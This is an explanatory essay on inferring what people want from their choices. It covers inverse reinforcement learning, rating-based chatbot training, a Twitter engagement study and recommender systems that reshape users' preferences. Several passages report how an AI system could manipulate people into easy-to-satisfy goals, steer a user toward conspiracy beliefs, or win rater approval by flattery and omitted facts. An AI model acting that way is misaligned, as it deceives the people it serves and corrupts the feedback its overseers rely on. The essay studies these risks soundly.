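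A reasonable explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of what these people wanted would have to include how much the digits distorted each price. The claim that reasonable explanations are longer is a conjecture, and it is hard to prove without first defining "reasonable". But the reversed explanation is enough to show the problem, because a rule that can't distinguish a goal from its opposite can't safely guide a machine that acts on someone's behalf.

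The earlier dispute about Joe, who chooses cake in the cafeteria and regrets it when he looks in the mirror, is a small example of this problem. Either he wants fruit and plans badly near cake, or he wants cake and judges himself too harshly afterwards. Asking him doesn't remove the ambiguity in principle, because his answer is also behaviour that a planner produced.

If an AI system manipulates or coerces a person into acting differently, all of her behaviour fits two explanations. She may now want something new and be pursuing it rationally, or she may want what she always did, but the system has overridden her ability to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system rewarded for satisfying people might favour the first explanation even if it assigned it a low probability, because it could give people new goals that are very easy to satisfy.

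### What the missing assumptions do

People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a sensible way to pursue a goal. For example, assuming that people usually choose what they like over what they dislike would rule out the speed-lover with a β of −1. Other assumptions are less widely shared. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, so an algorithm's conclusions may depend on whose assumptions its designers used.

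Examining how a person reached a choice can help reveal their goal. Suppose Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better cards. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the steps she followed, we might see whether she considered her cards or his manner. But we would need to know what each step in her brain represented, which requires assumptions of its own. In practice, we would watch what she did when she knew his cards.

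The softmax rule makes a strong assumption about planning: mistakes are random, and serious ones are rare. Even with this assumption, the reward remains ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior in one environment determines the reward only up to an arbitrary bonus for each state. Suppose we add a bonus when the commuter arrives at the station and subtract it when she leaves. Ignoring any discount for delay, the two cancel out over the journey, and her choices stay the same. We therefore can't tell from her route whether she enjoys waiting at the station.

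This may not matter if we only want to predict her route, but it could matter if the city changes its network. Watching people in several places helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from several environments will carry over to a new one, even if it isn't fully determined, as long as the consequences of actions differ enough between those environments.

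When several goals still fit the data, an algorithm can choose an action that wouldn't be too bad under any of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these goals the feasible set and recommend minimizing the worst possible loss across it. Suppose a city wants to give the commuter a travel pass just before its first train service starts. Her bus trips don't show whether she is a speed-lover or a saver.

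| | Value to a speed-lover | Value to a saver | Worst loss compared with her best pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail pass | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus pass | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Limited pass for both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The city should give her the limited pass. The 0.5 measures how much worse off its ignorance could leave her in this decision, which is often more useful than knowing how many goals fit the data. But this caution protects her only if her real goal is in the feasible set. If the city wrongly thought that a train had been running all along, it might rule out the possibility that she values speed and confidently send her a bus pass. If it assumed nothing about how she plans, the set would contain every possible goal, and the city would have no basis for choosing a pass.

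### People who are still learning what they like

A person who has just gained more options may not know what she likes yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone in this position, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

One approach first assumes only that a person learns well enough for her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, to shrink towards zero. An observer can then learn what she likes most by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. But he can't reliably learn how she ranks the other options. A viewer who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like them as much as thrillers, and her choices would be the same.

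They then assume that she settles into choosing by the softmax rule. Now her less favored choices show how much she likes each option. If β is 1 and she ends up watching thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent, the gaps in value are:

thrillers − comedies = ln(60 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.7

comedies − documentaries = ln(30 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.1

The observer's average error shrinks over time if the viewer's own estimates improve quickly enough and she keeps trying every option. A viewer who always chose her favorite would get what she wanted more often but would reveal less about the other options.

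These results support patience when interpreting choices from a new set of options. If carers came to Leon's town and he tried one for a week and then stopped, he might still be finding out what he liked. The inferences also depend heavily on the model of learning. The second model requires that people eventually know exactly how much they value each option, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The observer also has to know β. An observer who assumed it was 1 when it was really 2 would think the gaps in value between the kinds of film were twice as large as they are.

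### When watching isn't enough

Some people never correct their mistakes because they misread the results of their own choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from what she thinks happened. An observer knows which options she chose but not whether they succeeded.

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers 40 percent of its bad meals as good. She will think that 70 percent of the meals are good:

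0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

Her visits will follow the same pattern as those of a diner who perceives accurately and whose restaurant really is good 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no record of choices, however long, can distinguish two such people if the misperception is fixed and both start with the same beliefs. In simulations, statistical classifiers did no better than chance.

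They also studied confirmation bias, where the user becomes more likely to dismiss a failure as she grows more confident in an option. The observer can test for this bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a strongly biased user who was confident at the start keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could reliably tell the two apart after 16 rounds if it forced the user to stay with the option. It took 27 rounds if the observer caused failures only when the user chose the option herself, but this method imposed about 40 percent fewer failures on unbiased users.

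It would be easy to conclude that intervention solves the problem that watching couldn't, but the two results concern different biases.

| | Watching choices | Making an option fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed misperception | Can't reveal the bias | Can't reveal it if the user never mistakes failure for success; otherwise unknown |
| Confirmation bias | Unknown | Can reveal it if the bias is strong and the user confident enough |

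Biechy and colleagues acknowledge this and also that their simulations don't show how real people would behave. They consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and would prohibit fabricated results. A user might also be right to persist, for instance if she had good reason to think the failures were temporary.

In *CRED* (2026), a robot chooses an imaginary environment, generates two routes through it and asks a person which she prefers. To find out whether a commuter cares more about time or money, it could describe a city where the faster route costs more. If the faster route were also cheaper, her choice would not reveal her priority, because she would pick that route either way. This method is gentler than interfering with her real journeys, but she can say she would pay for the faster route without having to do so.

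Giving someone a real extra option avoids that weakness and, unlike forced failures, may make her better off. If the city ran a train for a week, the algorithm could learn more about the commuter from her first few trips than from years of bus journeys. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply, because it holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation, including one with a train. If she took the train, the algorithm would still have to assume that she tends to choose what she likes in order to infer that she prefers it.

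## Ratings and clicks as evidence of what people value

Companies train AI systems on the assumption that people tend to choose what they like. Chatbot developers collect ratings of their models' answers, and social media companies record what users click on, watch and reply to. Both then train systems to produce or show more of what people seemed to choose. But these choices, like other choices, can be misleading evidence of what people like, because raters and users have limited options and choose under conditions that can affect what they choose.

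### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict how a piece of text continues, which doesn't by itself make its answers helpful or safe. To improve them, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person called a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula linking scores to picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

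P(rater picks A over B) = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

This is the softmax rule with two options and a β of 1. If raters pick A 75 percent of the time, A's score must exceed B's by ln(75 ÷ 25), or about 1.1. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

Pooling the picks hides disagreement. If raters pick A 60 percent of the time, every rater may slightly favor A, or 60 percent may always pick A because it is funny while the rest always pick B because A mocks their religion. The scores of A and B differ by 0.4 in both cases, and a chatbot that maximizes the score will answer like A.

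Raters also work under instructions, usually for pay. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that raters typically judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and don't say what they would want for themselves. A rater who loves rude jokes may still mark the polite answer as less harmful. Like the students who wrote assigned essays about Castro, she is following instructions, so her pick is weak evidence of her own values, though it may be good evidence of which answer better meets the standard. Her pick also shows only which of two answers is better, and both may be bad.

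Collecting more ratings doesn't solve these problems. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists several distortions that persist however large the sample is. For example, people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, and some respondents tend to choose whichever option they see first or last. Rodemann and colleagues would rather train AI on explicit principles, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. That avoids some errors in the data, but someone still has to choose the principles, and a bad choice would affect everyone who used the system.

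### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products to show someone. In April 2023, Twitter's recommender ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Ranking tweets this way treats engagement as a revealed preference. But users can only engage with what the feed shows them, and they often react before thinking. For example, a user who stops to read an insult shows that it caught her attention, but she may wish she had never seen it.

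*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then read these tweets in random order, without first seeing them in their feeds, and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

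| | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

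Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. For political tweets, then, the algorithm kept people's attention with material they said they wanted less. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement seems to carry some information about what people want.

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might only reflect a taste for angry accounts. The comparison with recent tweets shows that the algorithm added anger beyond those choices. The comparison doesn't fully remove the algorithm's influence, though, since people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

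Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted, out of the roughly 20 that user had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Some people may want those attacks on reflection, so replacing clicks with survey answers won't necessarily produce a kinder feed.

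The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study captured only the ranking in use that February. The algorithm had also picked about half of the tweets available for the simulated feed. With a larger pool, users might have chosen civil tweets from people they disagreed with.

### When people use a product more and benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could produce such results even if it cared only about benefiting its users and not about advertising revenue. They compare such a company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it, even though some of them may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

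In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Each post has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. After each post, there is a probability q that her thoughtful side still wants more. Until it has had enough, each post is worth v to her on average, and after that posts are worth nothing. Viewing a post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, then on average:

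posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the posts she views while she still wants more, and the part with p covers those she views after she has had enough. Her thoughtful side decides whether to visit, and she stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
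|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | about 14 | about 14 |
| Hard to leave | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to leave | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even harder to leave | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell whether a rise from 10 posts to 14 had helped the user or reduced her benefit by almost half. If it kept making the feed harder to leave, her visits would keep getting longer until she suddenly quit.

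Gripping content isn't always bad for people. Suppose a change raised p from 0 to 0.5 but also made the posts a little better, so that v rose to 2.2. She would view 11 posts and gain 11, slightly more than before.

The model counts only the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's own. That assumption is hard to justify from choices alone, as the dispute about Joe and the cake showed, since someone might sincerely value an aimless hour of videos. But under the model, whether people come back is useful evidence, because the thoughtful side makes that decision. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that other researchers designed to learn from when users return. Return visits seem a better signal than time spent, although people can also return out of habit.

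### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences even if it could measure them perfectly, because a preference ranking leaves out the reasons and values behind it. Suppose two travelers prefer trains to planes, one because of carbon emissions and the other because she is afraid of flying. An assistant that knew only their rankings couldn't predict which traveler would welcome an emission-free flight.

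Pressure can also produce the same ranking. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that the rankings can't show which conditions should disqualify a choice, so that judgment has to come from elsewhere.

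A single score also forces a ranking on what Raskoff calls a hard choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An assistant that scored both options would favor one even if the person didn't, and might steer her towards it.

They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help her think through a hard choice without making it for her, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. Ratings would then be evidence of whether an answer meets the standard. Many raters already judge answers this way, so the proposal would partly change how developers describe their work. It would make a larger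 difference to an assistant that helps someone for years, because ratings of single answers don't show what would be good for her over that time.

Most AI alignment research still works with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led by a Google researcher, examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent of the papers, while 9 percent based values on principles. Most of the papers (79 percent) never defined or described values, and 91 percent didn't specify which group's values they meant. OpenAI was more careful in its 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with ratings, writing that the method aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

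These percentages probably overstate how much alignment research as a whole relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues started from four papers, mostly about learning from human feedback, and sampled papers that cited them. The reviewers also agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value, so the 79 percent figure is rough. But the four starting papers are very influential, so it matters that so many papers that build on them leave "values" undefined.

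### The case for keeping preference data

People don't have to justify their preferences, an advantage that richer accounts of value can easily lose. A family can rank the schools in its city without persuading an official that its reasons are good. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that economists have used preference models to design school choice systems and kidney exchanges, and that their own alternative is still mostly theoretical.

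An interpreter who looks behind a choice for the person's "real" values may mistake his own values for theirs. Barnes made this complaint about listeners who explain away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives. A developer who overruled every rating that seemed to come from prejudice or habit could likewise replace the raters' values with his own, and he would lose the check that their picks provide when they contradict him.

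Without preference data, people might have less say in how AI is aligned. Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace raters with language models because people are slow, expensive or unreliable. This can make it faster to apply a standard, but it removes people who could report that the standard is bad for their own lives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to keep preference data. They accept that a single score can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how they would trade cost against quality. They expect an assistant to learn each user's preferences as part of helping her.

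It seems sensible to keep using ratings and clicks but draw weaker conclusions from them about what people value. Developers could let raters reject both answers, ask some of them for their reasons, and report who the raters were. Each rating would still be a person's own judgment, and others would better understand what that person was judging.

### Systems that change what people want

A feed or a chatbot can also change its users' preferences, and their satisfaction is then poor evidence that it served them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100.

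| Whose judgment counts | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is when the system shows them | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximize engagement over time come closest to using Bob's judgment at each moment. Such a system would trade one bad day for many good ones, so it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Standard training on ratings comes closer to using his judgment at the end, because raters assess an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

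Relying on Bob's original judgment would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would try to return him to those beliefs if he changed his mind. Relying on a person's original judgment can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

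Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. A system that looked only one day ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first day brings a loss of 100. But it would also favor clickbait, which gets a click today and makes people trust the site less later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find that each either allows influence people might object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as if it had done nothing. This rule would stop the system from steering Bob toward conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could apply to a man who dreads exercise classes and comes to love them, and the rule would forbid the system from encouraging him to go.

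Whether a change is legitimate therefore depends on facts not included in the numbers, such as whether someone deceived him. Carroll and colleagues' deliberately simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but they can't show how often real systems change people in this way.

### Who decides which changes are legitimate

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and propose rules for how the systems may do it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being within five limits. Her preferences should remain coherent, she should endorse the result on reflection, and her beliefs should stay grounded in evidence. The system should not manipulate her, and it should leave her better able to direct her own life when the future is uncertain.

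Each limit needs a measure and a tolerance. For coherence, the measure adds up how strongly a person's different kinds of preference conflict over time, and the total must stay below the tolerance. But a person can become more coherent by giving up something worthwhile. For example, a system could make the obedient wife in Friedman's example more coherent by helping her suppress her disobedient desires.

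The test of endorsement has a similar weakness, because it uses the preferences the person ends up with. If Bob became a contented conspiracy theorist, he would pass the test, so the limits on manipulation and false beliefs would have to protect him. That protection depends largely on the definition of manipulation. The system would also have to infer all of these preferences from what people do and say, which again makes it difficult to separate their goals from their mistakes.

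The user is the obvious person to set the tolerances, but her requests may conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her first request, she can never change her mind, but if it always follows her latest one, the first was pointless.

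The company that runs the system is a worse judge of a change in its users when it profits from that change. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. A company that earns money from attention, for example, has a reason to call a compulsive habit a new interest. The public negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would limit the company's power to decide this. But they also recognize that many social norms are oppressive, so a standard that most people accept could still put pressure on a minority.

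The decision should probably be divided between public rules and users. The rules could forbid deception and require companies to disclose what they train their systems to change in users, while users could choose the direction of any change and reverse it. People who go to therapy already accept something similar when they let someone influence what they want for a purpose they have chosen. Alice could, for example, tell her assistant in advance to wait a day after she changes her mind before dropping her old instructions. That would give her time to reconsider, as long as the assistant didn't try to persuade her in the meantime.
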